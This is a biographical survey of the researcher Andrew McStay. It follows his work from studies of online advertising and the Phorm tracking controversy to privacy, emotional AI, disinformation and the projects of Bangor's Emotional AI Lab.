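# Andrew McStay: from advertising research to the Emotional AI Lab at Bangor University

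## Early work in London on online advertising and tracking

Andrew McStay is Professor of Technology and Society at Bangor University in Wales, where he directs the Emotional AI Lab, an international research centre. He studies emotional AI, which infers, responds to or interacts with human emotion using faces, voices, text or bodily signals. He also studies emulated empathy, machine behaviour that looks like understanding or caring about a person's feelings. According to Bangor University's profile, *Andrew McStay*, some of his recent papers concern soft law, meaning standards, codes and guidance that shape conduct without being legally binding. McStay chaired the group that wrote one example, a 2026 technical standard on emulated empathy.

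McStay came to his research from advertising. In an April 2013 blog post, he traced his book *Creativity and Advertising* to "my days spent studying/practicing creative advertising" alongside more senior practitioners, and to his dissatisfaction with how both the industry and academics defined creativity. By 2009 he was a Senior Lecturer at the London College of Communication, part of the University of the Arts London, attached to the college's master's degree in marketing communications.

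In *Privacy, online advertising and marketing techniques* (2006), McStay and Vian Bakir, who still writes with him twenty years later, argued that academics writing about online advertising worried on behalf of users but hardly studied what they did day to day or what they needed. They made this criticism of two separate literatures. Marketing scholars discussed the ethics of data-mining as a matter of regulation and self-regulation, while critics of new media discussed "dataveillance", the surveillance of people through the data they leave behind.

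### What people said about online adverts

Between 2004 and 2006, McStay interviewed audience members about creativity in online advertising. He published the results in 2010 in *A Qualitative Approach to Understanding Audience's Perceptions of Creativity in Online Advertising*. He started from a scheme by two researchers, Smith and Yang, who in 2004 had defined a creative advert as one that is both divergent (novel or unusual) and relevant (meaningful or valuable to its audience). He objected that they had built the scheme from earlier literature and the views of a single practitioner, and had theorised how audiences would respond without asking them.

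McStay recruited the participants himself. He sent a questionnaire to 100 people and got 41 back. From these he looked for people who differed as much as possible in time spent online, online shopping and exposure to adverts, and 13 agreed to keep a diary. They were seven women and six men, aged 22 to 60. Four worked in advertising, and the rest included students, office workers, people in law and a mother with newborn children in a semi-rural area.

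Each participant kept a diary for seven days in a booklet with a page per day, noting which adverts they saw, what they were doing at the time and how they felt. The booklet included prompts, such as how it felt to receive an uncannily well-targeted email. McStay collected the diaries in person and interviewed the participants within a few days. He avoided asking directly about creativity at this stage so that he would not suggest the idea to them.

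The second round came from snowHeads, a British forum for skiers and snowboarders. McStay wanted heavy internet users who had seen a lot of adverts, and he had been a member of the forum for over a year. He posted eight questions there, only one of them about creativity, followed up with the people who were willing to talk, and stopped at 28 because new themes had dried up. That makes 41 participants in all. (It is a different 41 from the people who returned the questionnaire, which is a trap for anyone skimming the paper.)

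The published article covers only two aspects of relevance, one of which is whether an advert fits its context. Participants thought display adverts, such as banners and pop-ups, almost always had nothing to do with the page or their reason for visiting it. They thought search adverts were much better. "Google's got it about right," one person told McStay. Another didn't consider a company's own website advertising, because she had gone looking for it and it gave her technical information she wanted. McStay distinguished "push" material, which arrives uninvited, from "pull" material, which a person has asked for. Participants approved of adverts that fitted into their search for information, but not of those that got in its way.

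The other part is intrusiveness, which Smith and Yang's scheme had left out. One participant compared pop-ups to a door-to-door salesman with a foot in the door. Another, who was thinking of buying a laptop, said she would go to neither Dell nor eBay because their adverts had annoyed her. A single woman who had received no Valentine's cards was looking up addresses for work when a banner for Hilton hotels began to fill her screen with expanding hearts and an invitation to take her perfect someone away for the weekend. McStay thought the advert intruded in two ways: she could not avoid it, and it was based on a wrong assumption about her life, which was a painful subject for her. Better targeting would have avoided the second problem, but the advertiser would have had to know that she was single.

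McStay wrote that so small a study could not be generalised to a wider population. Generalising is harder still because over two thirds of the participants came from a ski forum. Many of its members were professional and fairly wealthy, and they knew more about marketing than the other participants did. Some also knew him from his posts. The study is good evidence of the kinds of annoyance that exist, and it makes a fair case that Smith and Yang had missed one, but it doesn't show how common each kind is.

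The same caution applies to its most policy-relevant passage. McStay reported an apparent consensus that highly targeted advertising was acceptable, but also a lot of distrust of advertisers. He then suggested that advertising which asks people to opt in "may fare better" than advertising which makes them opt out, especially with an incentive attached. He had not asked participants about opting in or out; he inferred this from how much they valued being in control, and worded it as an inference. He returned to the subject of consent in a 2013 paper on cookies.

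He was also open about his own views. He began the study with an antipathy to online commerce, but this softened over the three years because advertising paid for the email, blogs and forums he used, and it seemed unfair for their makers to go unpaid. He still wanted free services to state plainly that they were funded by advertising, he disliked spyware, and he admitted to "a romantic flame" for a web based on community and open-source tools. He called his position "riddled with contradiction and tension" and argued that this helped him to understand participants on either side. His mixed views also help to explain his first reactions to a company called Phorm.

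### A textbook in a hurry

Before that study came out, McStay published *Digital Advertising* with Palgrave Macmillan in late 2009. In *New book*, a message to a mailing list of internet researchers, he gave what he called "the sales pitch". The book would cover the business and its formats, dataveillance, users' perceptions, creativity, and the law in the United States, Europe and Britain. He meant it to be friendly to students and to bridge a divide between business writing on the subject and critical or cultural writing.

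Iain MacRury reviewed the book for the journal *Cultural Sociology* in 2012. He identified two stated aims, to describe the main trends in digital advertising and to reflect on arguments about how to think of digital media, and judged that McStay had broadly achieved both. But he criticised McStay for spending little time on definitions, so that "digital advertising" came to cover most of digital marketing and at times almost any kind of data, including hospital records. He also found that the book rested on "little systematic empirical research", mostly collating industry surveys and statements with a few interviews. In his view, McStay wrote little about what had stayed the same, the discussion questions were sometimes enormous, and the tone was at times "a bit 'bloggy'".

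MacRury partly excused most of these faults. He thought a narrower book would have been a less useful survey, and that the book's immediacy was its main strength. The complaint about evidence matters most for McStay's development, because the diaries and interviews show that he could study users systematically when he set out to. Phorm gave him a single case to study in depth, which the survey format had not.

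### Phorm and the reading of internet traffic

Online behavioural advertising shows people adverts chosen from a record of what they have done online. It usually relies on cookies, which are short strings of text stored by the browser. When someone opens a web page with a slot for an advert, an advertising network fills the slot and sends a cookie with the advert. When the same browser later opens a page on another site in the network, it sends the cookie back, so the network can link the two visits. After enough visits, the network can guess at an interest, such as car insurance, and sell the next slot to a company that wants to reach people with that interest.

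Marketing Week's *Targeted online advertising casts the shadow of privacy concerns* (2009) distinguished between tracking on a single site, tracking across a network of sites, and tracking across the entire internet using records held by internet service providers. Phorm proposed the third kind, which was the most controversial.

Phorm was an advertising technology company formerly known as 121Media. Its system used deep-packet inspection. An internet provider can deliver packets of data by reading only their source and destination addresses, but deep-packet inspection also reads their contents as they pass through the provider's network. The free-expression magazine Index on Censorship gave the example of a customer of the telecoms company BT who visits many health websites because they are worried about swine flu. BT's network would build a profile from that browsing, and the customer would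 then see more adverts for health products on any site that had joined Phorm's advertising network.

Phorm's system also used cookies, so the contrast with ordinary advertising networks was less clear than campaigners sometimes suggested. Equipment at the internet provider could divert a customer's request to a machine inside the provider's own network. That machine checked whether the customer had opted out and, if not, found the number that identified them in the system. The cookie identified the customer, and inspecting their traffic supplied the information recorded about them. The important difference is coverage. An ordinary advertising network learns only about visits to sites that deal with it, and people can avoid those sites or delete the cookie. An internet provider carries all of its customers' web traffic, so they can only be sure of avoiding it by leaving that provider.

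Dobbs (2009), in *Phorm*, defended the technology as a "paradigm shift" in both the privacy of user data and the sorting of audiences. The company said the profiling took place inside the provider's network and was completely anonymous. According to IT Pro's *A short history of Phorm*, it also promised faster broadband, paid for by the new revenue, and the rescue of newspapers.

Richard Clayton, a computer security researcher, thought the anonymity was beside the point. In *Objecting to Phorm*, an essay for the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, he asked readers to imagine the postal service steaming open their letters to work out their interests and deliver "a better class of junk mail". The comparison is strong because it separates the question of whether a carrier should open the mail from the question of who can learn that a particular person has been reading about swine flu.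 Phorm's publicity ran the two together, though anonymity addresses only the second.

The public row began in 2008, when it emerged that BT had tried out the system on customers without their consent. McStay (2008), in *UK government responds on Phorm*, reported on his blog that September that the government was satisfied that Phorm conformed to EU data law, provided that any future use came with consent and an easy way to opt out. But Information Age's *Bad Phorm?* quoted Viviane Reding, the European commissioner responsible, calling in April 2009 for Britain to change its national laws. BT dropped the system the same year. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, logged a *Guardian* report from February 2009 that Britain's five mobile networks had also inspected the contents of packets, in a trial covering about half of the country's mobile web traffic.

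In the spring of 2009 McStay attended a public meeting that Phorm held at the London School of Economics. The speakers included Phorm's founder, Kent Ertugrul, and the former Chancellor Norman Lamont, a board member. Most of the presentation was about money. Phorm argued that three quarters of web users would not pay for content, print newspapers were losing readers, and broadband providers had little reason to invest while customers paid a flat rate. McStay noticed that many of the benefits promised to consumers, such as more relevant adverts, were also available from systems that match adverts to the page they appear on and need no record of anyone's browsing. His observation follows from his diary study, where people praised search adverts for that kind of fit.

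During questions, he asked about users and deep-packet inspection, how users perceived privacy, and whether they cared about being able to opt in or out. Ertugrul replied that users did care about privacy, but that it was a matter of practice, not technology, and there was no time for a follow-up. When someone else asked why the company was so coy about opt-in and opt-out, Ertugrul said each provider would decide what was best for its own customers. But Phorm's staff had told outside technical experts that they favoured opt-out because they expected it to bring more people into the system.

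McStay described the evening at length on his blog, mostly without comment. A reader objected that he had taken Phorm's publicity "a bit too seriously" and attributed this to the subject he taught. The reader said the controversy was about how the company collected its data and had nothing to do with advertising. McStay replied that he was surprised to see the post described as slanted, since "I really haven't made my mind up yet". He conceded that the public relations team was doing a good job, given the company's past as 121Media, and that the degree of anonymity impressed him, and he asked where the reader would draw the line.

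Another reader gave the better answer, arguing that no bank would let someone listen to its conversations with customers and in effect sell the information to competitors, so a business should not have to accept the same thing online. The reader also argued that most people would not want to be followed around by someone with a clipboard, and that the default should be no profiling until both parties to a communication had given explicit and informed consent. This goes further than anything McStay had suggested in his study, because it gives websites a say as well as their visitors.

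His sympathy faded slowly. Later that April, Phorm launched "Stop Phoul Play", a website that accused its critics of a smear campaign. McStay (2009), in *Phorm come out clubbing from the ropes*, agreed with the *Guardian* that the tone was bizarre and somewhat desperate. He called the move "perplexing" and said that the campaign group NoDPI, one of Phorm's targets, had certainly not intimidated him. An anonymous commenter wrote "Awful company" below the piece. McStay's own language grew stronger only two years later, when NoDPI accused Phorm of inventing clients, awards and staff CVs in the United States. McStay (2011), in *NoDPI on "Phorm Interactive"*, attributed the allegations to NoDPI and said the affair was "verging on the ridiculous".

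### Users as part of the machine

The blog shows McStay forming his opinion of Phorm. His academic paper on the case, *Profiling Phorm* (McStay, 2011), published in *Surveillance & Society*, more broadly challenged how scholars criticise advertising. They had mostly interpreted the images and wording of adverts. McStay argued that this was of little use once advertising had come to depend on surveillance and technical systems. Someone could study a health advert for hours without learning why it appeared on one person's screen and not on another's.

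For an alternative, he went back to Dallas Smythe, a Canadian political economist who argued in 1977 that commercial broadcasters sell audiences rather than programmes. The programmes attract viewers, and the broadcaster sells those viewers' attention to advertisers. On Smythe's account, the audience is the commodity, and its members also do unpaid work for the advertisers by watching.

McStay kept Smythe's idea of the audience as a commodity but changed the audience's part in producing it. In Smythe's day, broadcasters estimated the size and make-up of a television audience from samples, sold it in bulk, and sent everyone the same advert. In behavioural advertising, each person's browsing feeds back into the system and helps determine what they see next, and their response feeds back in turn. McStay called this loop "autopoietic", a term from biology for a system that keeps producing itself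 from its own components, and he treated users as a fundamental component.

This strengthens Smythe's claim in one respect. Whether watching television counts as work is debatable, but a web user's contribution is much easier to identify, because without the record of browsing there is no profile to sell. This doesn't show that the exchange is unfair. At the time of the diary study, McStay thought that the makers of free services deserved payment, and the loop alone does not refute that view.

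The argument gets round the defence that had impressed him in 2009, because *Profiling Phorm* deals expressly with profiling that does not identify anyone personally. A system can turn someone's behaviour into a product, and use it to steer what they see, without learning their name.

*The Mood of Information*, published by Continuum in the same year, extended this to book length. The publisher's description, in McStay's announcement of the same title, says the book aims to move from reading adverts as symbols to studying the flows of information behind them. It says that newer forms of advertising turn "experience and subjectivity" into commodities. The title refers to the preferences, desires and orientations that software infers from behaviour, and that reflect a person's way of being at a given time. In *Marxist Critiques of Online Advertising?*, McStay compared his two books for a colleague.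 He called *Digital Advertising* the more general account and said that *The Mood of Information* dealt more directly with behavioural systems, the audience as a commodity and ways of "pre-empting 'being'", meaning acting on what people are about to want before they have said so.

He also listed sentiment mining among the second book's topics. Sentiment mining uses software to identify opinions and feelings in what people write, whereas Phorm had only inferred people's interests from the pages they visited. The topic brought him close to the technologies he would soon call empathic media, which sense people's feelings and respond to them.

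## Move to Bangor: privacy, empathic media and disinformation

McStay was still in London in January 2010, but he had a Bangor address by the time he announced *The Mood of Information*, published in 2011. Bangor University's *New book by Andrew McStay* (2013) calls him a lecturer, and Routledge's page for the book, *Creativity and Advertising*, gives his title as Lecturer in Media Culture. He later became Reader in Advertising and Digital Media (a rank just below professor in British universities) and then Professor of Digital Life. He held the latter title when the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, posted a biography of him some time after his 2018 book. Bangor University now lists him as Professor in Technology and Society, in its law school.

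McStay started at Bangor in the School of Creative Studies and Media, and his later change of school fits the change in his subject. He moved from studying how advertisers track people to asking what is wrong with it, and then to asking what the law should do about machines that read feelings.

### Consent, and privacy as something felt

McStay's diary study had suggested that adverts might fare better if people opted in to them. A 2009 European directive, usually called the Cookie Directive, made this a practical question by requiring behavioural advertisers to get people's consent, where before they had only had to let people opt out. *I consent* (McStay, 2012), which *New Media & Society* printed in June 2013, examined what the EU's working party of data protection authorities, the British government and the advertising industry each meant by consent. The paper took its standard from health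 care, which has long experience of informed consent, and ended with advice to advertisers on how to ask for consent properly.

Medicine sets a high standard for consent because a doctor has to explain the procedure and get agreement before starting. An advertising network that tracks people first and offers an opt-out later doesn't meet that standard. But the comparison is weaker in one respect, because patients are rarely asked to consent to surgery and have someone to question when they are, whereas a web user may face a request on every new site. At the Open Rights Group's conference in June 2013, Vodafone's privacy counsel said that businesses treated privacy as a set of rules to obey at the lowest possible cost. McStay wrote on his blog that consent was turning into "a compliance machine", and he suggested putting pressure on companies through their reputations, since they care about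 their brands.

McStay's book *Privacy and Philosophy* came out in 2014. He said he was less interested in finding the definition of privacy than in exploring several ways of conceiving it, partly because his students had such different ideas of what the word meant. The blurb lists 23 thinkers, from Plato to Wittgenstein. The subtitle, *New Media and Affective Protocol*, refers to the book's main idea, that privacy is a felt ("affective") rule for how people deal with each other and with machines. He thought privacy could also be pleasant, as when people get into their own car or arrive home and close the door.

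He applied the idea to television in February 2014, in an article about Sky, Xbox and Verizon. Behavioural advertising was about to reach the living room through devices such as Microsoft's Kinect, a sensor that can scan a room and the people in it. If the sensor registered two people on a sofa, the television could show an advert to suit them. The company could do this without knowing their names, so it could defend the system as anonymous, as Phorm had defended its own. But a stranger who watched them from behind the curtains would be breaking a rule that everyone understands, even without knowing their names. McStay thought such systems were coming very close to showing qualities of empathy.

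Basing privacy on feeling is difficult because people who don't know about a sensor feel no intrusion, and people who get used to one may stop minding. Hidden sensing is surely among the worst intrusions, so something besides discomfort must explain why it is wrong. McStay later looked for that explanation in intimacy and then in dignity.

### What counts as empathic media

*Privacy and Philosophy* has a chapter on Heidegger, moods and empathic media, according to the Emotional AI Lab's *Outputs*. In *Empathic media and advertising*, McStay (2016) defined empathic media as "technologies that track bodies and react to emotions and intentions". Bangor University credits him with coining the term and developing from it the more specific concept of "emotional AI", which covers systems that use machine learning and affective computing. Rosalind Picard's academic work in the 1990s founded affective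 computing, the attempt to make computers sense and respond to emotion.

Behavioural profiling uses a browsing record to guess at someone's interests, whereas empathic media use signals such as facial expression, tone of voice or heart rate to guess how someone feels. Profiling depends on recognising the same browser again, but a face scanner can be used on someone who passes it only once. The two can be combined, and several of the advertising people McStay interviewed wanted to feed emotional data into the automated systems that already buy and place adverts.

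McStay's definition of "empathic" technology does not require the machine to feel anything. In *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life*, McStay (2020) described the technology as "weak, narrow and task-based". Software takes in features of a face or voice and outputs the name of an emotion for another process to use. A friend who notices that someone is upset, by contrast, draws on knowing them and may be upset as well.

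### The fellowship and an advert that scanned faces

The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), a British public funder, paid for the fieldwork. MeCCSA, the British association for media and cultural studies, lists the award as a fellowship of £133,375 called "Empathic Media: Theory-building and knowledge-exchange with industry, regulators and NGOs". Bangor University calls the scheme an AHRC Early Career Fellowship, although McStay had already written four books of his own when it began in September 2015. MeCCSA's table gives the end date as February 2017, while Bangor University's *Professor Andrew McStay* gives September 2017.

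McStay conducted 108 interviews of about an hour each between 2015 and 2017. He spoke to people in advertising, policing, insurance, education, games, mental health and the sex toy business, as well as lawyers, regulators and privacy campaigners, from countries including the United States, Israel, Russia and South Korea. MacRury had found this kind of systematic research lacking in *Digital Advertising*.

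The 2016 paper used the first 90 or so interviews and concentrated on one advert. In London in 2015, the agency M&C Saatchi and two partners put up a poster for a fictional coffee brand called Bahio. Hidden Kinect cameras classed viewers' expressions as happy, sad or neutral. The software replaced whichever parts of the advert did not get a positive reaction, so the poster evolved over many viewings. The system stored no images of faces. Dave Cox of M&C Saatchi told McStay that the agency had invented the brand because real clients would not want their brands linked to "spooky" advertising.

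M&C Saatchi also helped to write the interview questions, along with the Information Commissioner's Office (Britain's data protection regulator), the advertising industry's self-regulator and the campaign group Privacy International. This must have helped with access, but it also gave the company behind the case study a say in how McStay studied it. The company's involvement doesn't seem to have made the industry's answers more guarded. Rory Sutherland of Ogilvy & Mather called using emotional analytics in public without identifying people "absolutely gorgeous". Two of his colleagues said advertisers should avoid using someone's negative mental state to sell to them. An interviewee from the advertising technology firm DataXu, speaking for himself, saw a large opportunity in negative states and said, "Yes, it's manipulative, but that's advertising".

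McStay then asked whether the Bahio poster was legal. European data protection law applies when information identifies a person or singles them out. A senior European Commission official said the practice was legal without consent if nobody could link the data to a person. Ashley Roughton, a lawyer, flatly disagreed, arguing that identification is always possible because there might be only one person at the bus stop all day. Daniel Tench, another lawyer, thought identification might not settle the matter. He pointed to privacy cases about newspaper photographs of the children of J. K. Rowling and Paul Weller, which depended more on intrusion, and to a 2015 case against Google in which distress counted as harm even without financial loss.

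McStay based his case for intimacy on this. He argued that people have an interest in controlling data about their emotions, even when it identifies nobody, because it may still concern something close to the core of a person. His practical advice was milder than his argument. He encouraged trade bodies to consider meaningful consent even for anonymous systems, but did not propose a new legal class of data. He described his approach as "watch, wait, see and, if need be, act", and admitted that readers who knew the history of self-regulation in advertising would find it unsatisfactory.

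The paper also reported a November 2015 survey in which the polling firm ICM Unlimited asked 2,068 people in Britain about outdoor adverts that scan faces and change if the reaction is not positive. Half were not OK with this, 33% were OK with it if the data was anonymous, 8% were OK with linking the data to personal information, and 9% did not know. Gender, class and region made no significant difference, but age did. In the youngest group 34% objected, compared with 61% of those aged 65 and over.

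These figures support McStay's argument more strongly than he showed. Half the respondents refused even though they could have chosen anonymous collection, so identification can't be their only objection. But far more people accepted anonymous collection than identified collection, so identification plainly bothers many. All the survey's options concerned identification, and none offered the opt-in consent McStay was recommending, so the survey can't show how many objectors would have agreed if asked first.

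### A weak consensus

In the 2020 paper, McStay used the same material to study a broader subject, emotional AI of any kind that does not identify people. He analysed the 33 interviews that had dealt with this: 21 with industry, six with privacy organisations and six with lawyers, self-regulators and policymakers. He also included a workshop from September 2016, where 21 people, ten of them from technology companies, drew up ethical rules for using data about emotions. They agreed that data should not be collected covertly and that benefit to users should come before commercial gain.

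He also reported all five questions from the 2015 survey, which covered social media, games, interactive films and voice search as well as billboards. On average 50.6% were not OK with the technology, 30.7% accepted it if anonymous, 8.3% accepted it with identification, and 10.4% did not know. (The head counts printed beside these averages belong to the billboard question alone, so the two columns do not match.)

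The main finding was what McStay called a "weak consensus" on the need for privacy. He had expected the campaigners to be more hostile. Gus Hosein of Privacy International said that emotional AI "freaks me out", but he also saw benefits in new technology if people had control and a say in the outcome. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, did not mind a phone that noticed his anger and calmed him down, provided he knew about it. Companies favoured opt-in consent and complained about the lack of clear rules. The exceptions were advertising and retail, where few interviewees were troubled by reading emotions in public if the data was not legally personal.

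McStay acknowledged that the companies' agreement had much to do with fear of bad publicity. One large technology firm told him that this fear among its clients had held emotion detection back more than any technical problem. He expected the agreement to collapse once the technology stopped seeming creepy, and concluded that governments should regulate before then, a large change from his earlier position of watching and waiting. The agreement was among people with a professional interest, and McStay conceded that the public as a whole did not share it. Companies' statements to a privacy researcher in interviews are also weak evidence of what they will do.

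His reasoning had also shifted, with dignity replacing intimacy as the basis for much of his 2016 argument. He now held that human experience has value in itself and that nobody should appropriate it for gain. He also argued that privacy can belong to a group, borrowing an image from the philosopher Luciano Floridi in which a sardine thinks the net is meant for it, when the fishermen want the whole shoal. Commuters on one railway line, for instance, could get different treatment from people elsewhere in the city because of their collective emotional reactions, even if nobody identified individual passengers.

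His proposed legal remedy is less convincing. McStay thought member states could use their power under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to add their own conditions for biometric data. But as he had explained earlier in the paper, the regulation defines biometric data as personal data that allows or confirms someone's unique identification. A poster like Bahio's falls outside the rest of the regulation because it doesn't identify anyone, so it would seem to fall outside this power too.

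### *Emotional AI* and the trouble with faces

McStay's book *Emotional AI* (2018), which gave the later lab its name, came out between the two papers. It drew more fully on the interviews, with chapters on social media, games, faces, voice assistants, virtual reality, shops, wearable devices and Dubai's attempt to measure the city's happiness. McStay thought emotion could help machines adapt to people and places, and the book did not oppose machines that deal with feelings. In a passage quoted by the literary scholar Dorothy Butchard, he wrote that AI had historically put "intellect rather than feeling" first, and that this repeated a "historic injustice in Western thought" towards the emotions.

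That is close to the vendors' sales pitch. Gabi Zijderveld of Affectiva, which sells facial coding, similarly told McStay that smart systems largely lacked an understanding of emotion and were worse for it. McStay disagreed with the vendors about the terms on which machines should deal with emotion, and the last two chapters of *Emotional AI* discuss identification, the lack of suitable law, and dignity.

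One chapter is called "Leaky emotions", after the assumption that feelings leak out through the face. Facial coding is mostly based on the work of the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who argued that people everywhere express and recognise a small set of basic emotions in the same way. If they were wrong, much of what the industry sells is guesswork. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, compared the method to phrenology. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued more carefully in 2019 that similar facial movements can express different emotions, so software can't infer anger from a scowl.

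McStay accepted the problem Barrett and her colleagues raised but called the comparison with phrenology "extreme", partly because the people who build these systems already know that single labels rarely capture a complex emotion. Elnar Hajiyev of Realeyes, another facial coding firm, had told him in an interview that people watching adverts are often expressionless, which leads software to mislabel them, and that in Japan a smile depends so much on social context that it is a poor guide to happiness. Zijderveld replied that Affectiva had analysed millions of faces from 75 countries and that machine learning could correct for cultural differences.

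Knowing about a fault does not fix it, and Affectiva's reply depends on having some independent way to check what all those people felt. McStay's better point is that greater accuracy would probably mean more surveillance. If a face means little without its context, companies will want to know where the person is, what they are doing and how fast their heart is beating.

The objection is a problem for the argument from intimacy, because it is harder to say that a scanner has taken something intimate if it records only the shape of a mouth. The argument from dignity is less affected, because it holds that treating people's faces as material for measurement is wrong whether or not the measurement works.

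### Transparency and false news with Vian Bakir

McStay first studied state surveillance through his work with Vian Bakir, his co-author since 2006. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. At the Open Rights Group conference that same week, Caspar Bowden, formerly Microsoft's chief privacy adviser, spoke about the agency's PRISM programme. By McStay's account, Bowden described it as splitting off internet traffic with deep-packet inspection, the technique McStay had studied in Phorm.

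By November he, Bakir and their Bangor colleague Martina Feilzer were presenting a paper on "forced transparency", their term for exposing people to view without giving them a choice. DATA-PSST!, a seminar series on transparency, privacy, security, surveillance and trust, followed in December 2014. The Economic and Social Research Council funded it with £30,365, according to MeCCSA. Bangor University's *‘Veillance’* lists Bakir as the principal investigator.

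The seminars contributed to his work on emotion. He spoke about empathic media at one of them, at King's College London in September 2015. The Bahio paper appeared in a special issue on "veillance", the inventor Steve Mann's term for watching in all directions, including citizens watching those who watch them. McStay ended that paper by considering how people might resist, such as by dazzling cameras with infrared light, pulling strange faces, or putting "EMOTION DETECTION IS THEFT" stickers on billboards. He suspected that they would need a more collective response if regulation failed completely.

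Bakir and McStay then turned to disinformation in *Fake News and the Economy of Emotions*, dated 2018 in Bangor University's *Professor Andrew McStay* and 2017 by the Emotional AI Lab. The paper examined the 2016 US presidential election and brought McStay back to advertising. Websites earn money from attention, so an invented story that makes people angry or delighted can earn as much as a true one, and it costs less to produce. Bakir and McStay were more worried that software might eventually write news and tailor it to each reader's emotional reactions. They wanted policymakers to examine digital advertising more closely, both as a cause of fake news and as a way to cut off its income.

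Their book *Optimising Emotions, Incubating Falsehoods* (dated 2022 by the lab and January 2023 by Bangor) extended the argument beyond one election. They argued that optimising emotion for commercial and political gain is a primary cause of false information online. Platforms promote what holds people's attention, emotional material holds it well, and people who invent stories can make them as provocative as they like. They considered remedies involving governments, platforms, advertisers, political campaigners, news organisations and schools. In evidence to Parliament in 2022, they argued that supplying authoritative information was not enough and that "dialling down emotion" had to be part of the answer.

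The argument works best for hoaxes made for money, where removing the income should remove much of the motive. It is less complete for political falsehoods, because parties and governments lied to the public long before anyone could optimise a news feed, and some people share false stories because they suit what they already believe. Emotion also draws attention to true reports of war and famine, and a platform that demoted all emotional content would make some of these reports harder to find. It is therefore safer to target the reward for provoking people than emotional content itself.

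## The Emotional AI Lab: projects, grants and collaborators

McStay writes on his website's *Research* page that he founded the Emotional AI Lab, but he doesn't say when. The earliest dated evidence of the lab is a post on its website from 17 October 2019, and Edinburgh Law School's *Emotional AI research team awarded ESRC co-funded project* (2020) mentioned it the following January. The lab's list of outputs goes back to 2014, but the early entries are mostly works that McStay wrote alone or with Bakir, so the list doesn't show when the lab began.

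The lab's members belong to several universities and work in media studies, sociology, criminology and law. The Emotional AI Lab calls itself independent because it is funded by competitive, peer-reviewed grants and sets its own research questions. That is mostly fair, but funders choose the themes of the grant competitions. Two of the lab's early grants came from schemes for joint British and Japanese research, which helps explain why a group based in north Wales does so much work on Japan.

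### Two grants for work with Japan

The first was a UK-Japan Connections grant from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council. Bangor University dates the project from January 2019 to June 2020 and lists McStay as principal investigator. He and Bakir ran workshops in Tokyo and London with Lachlan Urquhart and Peter Mantello. Urquhart teaches technology law at Edinburgh, and Mantello, of Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University, studies predictive policing and surveillance through data.

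*Report on Emotional AI, Japan & UK* (McStay, 2019) lists delegates from Nvidia, Privacy International, the UK Cabinet Office and the Japanese Ministry of Defence, among many others. The team concluded that current models of emotion were questionable. Industry delegates wanted regulation because it would give them certainty, and companies had told McStay much the same in his earlier interviews. The team also thought that ethics should consider respect as well as privacy, and that city planners should consider the "metaphysical/spiritual" side of cities, or cold ideas of efficiency would dominate.

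McStay (2021) took this further in *Emotional AI, Ethics, and Japanese Spice*, arguing that Japanese philosophers since 1868, including Yukichi Fukuzawa and Nishida Kitaro, have lessons for AI ethics everywhere. His subtitle lists these as community, wholeness, sincerity and heart. An ethics of community suits his earlier concern about groups of commuters whom nobody identifies individually. But a Meiji-period philosopher is a poor guide to what people in Osaka now think of a camera in a shop, so the team had to ask them.

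The second grant, "Emotional AI in Cities", paid for this. The ESRC contributed £497,710 and the Japan Science and Technology Agency 29,645,000 yen. Edinburgh Law School put the full cost at about £710,000. The project was one of six in a joint UK-Japan programme, according to Northumbria University. McStay (2019), in *Emotional AI team grant win from UKRI-JST Joint Call on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that emotion-sensing had moved in about five years from start-ups to the largest companies in Japan and the West. He wanted to study good uses as well as bad ones.

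The team planned to work from January 2020 to December 2022. Mantello's half ended in September 2023 and, according to Bangor University's records, McStay's continued until October 2024. Mantello (2023) wrote in *Emotional AI in Cities* that the two teams met in Tokyo for four days at the start, but that the pandemic then forced them to do most of their research online.

The members divided the subject by expertise. Urquhart combined law with computing and had already written with McStay about what EU data rules meant for emotional AI in public places. Diana Miranda, a criminologist then at Northumbria, knew about surveillance technology. In Japan, Hiroshi Miyashita worked on privacy law, Hiromi Tanaka on gender and digital media, and Nader Ghotbi on health and on ethics across cultures. Alexander Laffer, who was not one of the original investigators, worked on the public workshops. He published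 the transcripts in *Attitudes towards emotional artificial intelligence use* (Laffer, 2022) for other researchers to use.

Mantello's team interviewed people at companies including Toyota, IBM Japan, SoftBank Robotics and Empath, a Tokyo firm whose software detects the emotional states of callers and workers in call centres. They also commissioned two online surveys, one on emotional AI in general and one on its use in health care, each with at least 2,000 full responses. The polling company had to find at least 400 people in each age group from the twenties to the sixties. Groups of this size are good for comparing ages, but the overall averages don't represent Japan's population, a large share of which is over 70. The questionnaire had 94 questions plus five on demographics, so respondents may well have tired of it.

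Mantello mainly objected that companies design these systems mostly in the West and sell them everywhere with little adjustment for culture. Countries differ in how workers see their employers, for example, so software that scores an employee's attitude may be less accurate in one place than another. He also thought the same measurement could be good or bad depending on its use. Monitoring stress in an office may be invasive, but a heart-rate sensor could save a firefighter's life.

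The British and Japanese researchers called their 2024 final report *Can we live well with Emotional AI? It depends*. The firefighter example shows why that answer is reasonable, but a regulator still has to decide which uses are acceptable. In his report, Mantello called Ekman's theory of universal emotions "now-discredited" and asked whether emotional AI was science or "scientism", yet he also expected elderly patients to need AI that could relate to them emotionally. These positions are compatible only if a machine can comfort someone without reading their feelings very accurately.

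### Toys and manipulation

A separate grant, "Rights of Childhood: Affective Computing and Data Protection", ran from July 2019 to December 2020. McStay worked on this subject with Gilad Rosner, a privacy researcher with expertise in children's data. In *Emotional artificial intelligence in children's toys and devices*, McStay and Rosner (2021) studied "emotoys", which respond to a child's face and voice. They interviewed regulators, academics, privacy campaigners and companies, and surveyed parents in the UK.

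The leading theme in the interviews was "generational unfairness". A similar concern had come up in earlier debates about "sharenting", parents posting about their children online. In both cases adults create a record of a child who is too young to object and may have to live with the consequences. Some experts saw good uses for toys that nudge children. Others spoke of "outright manipulation" of children and parents who are stressed, worn out or unsure about technology. These were professional judgements about a young market, and the study did not measure how such toys affect children.

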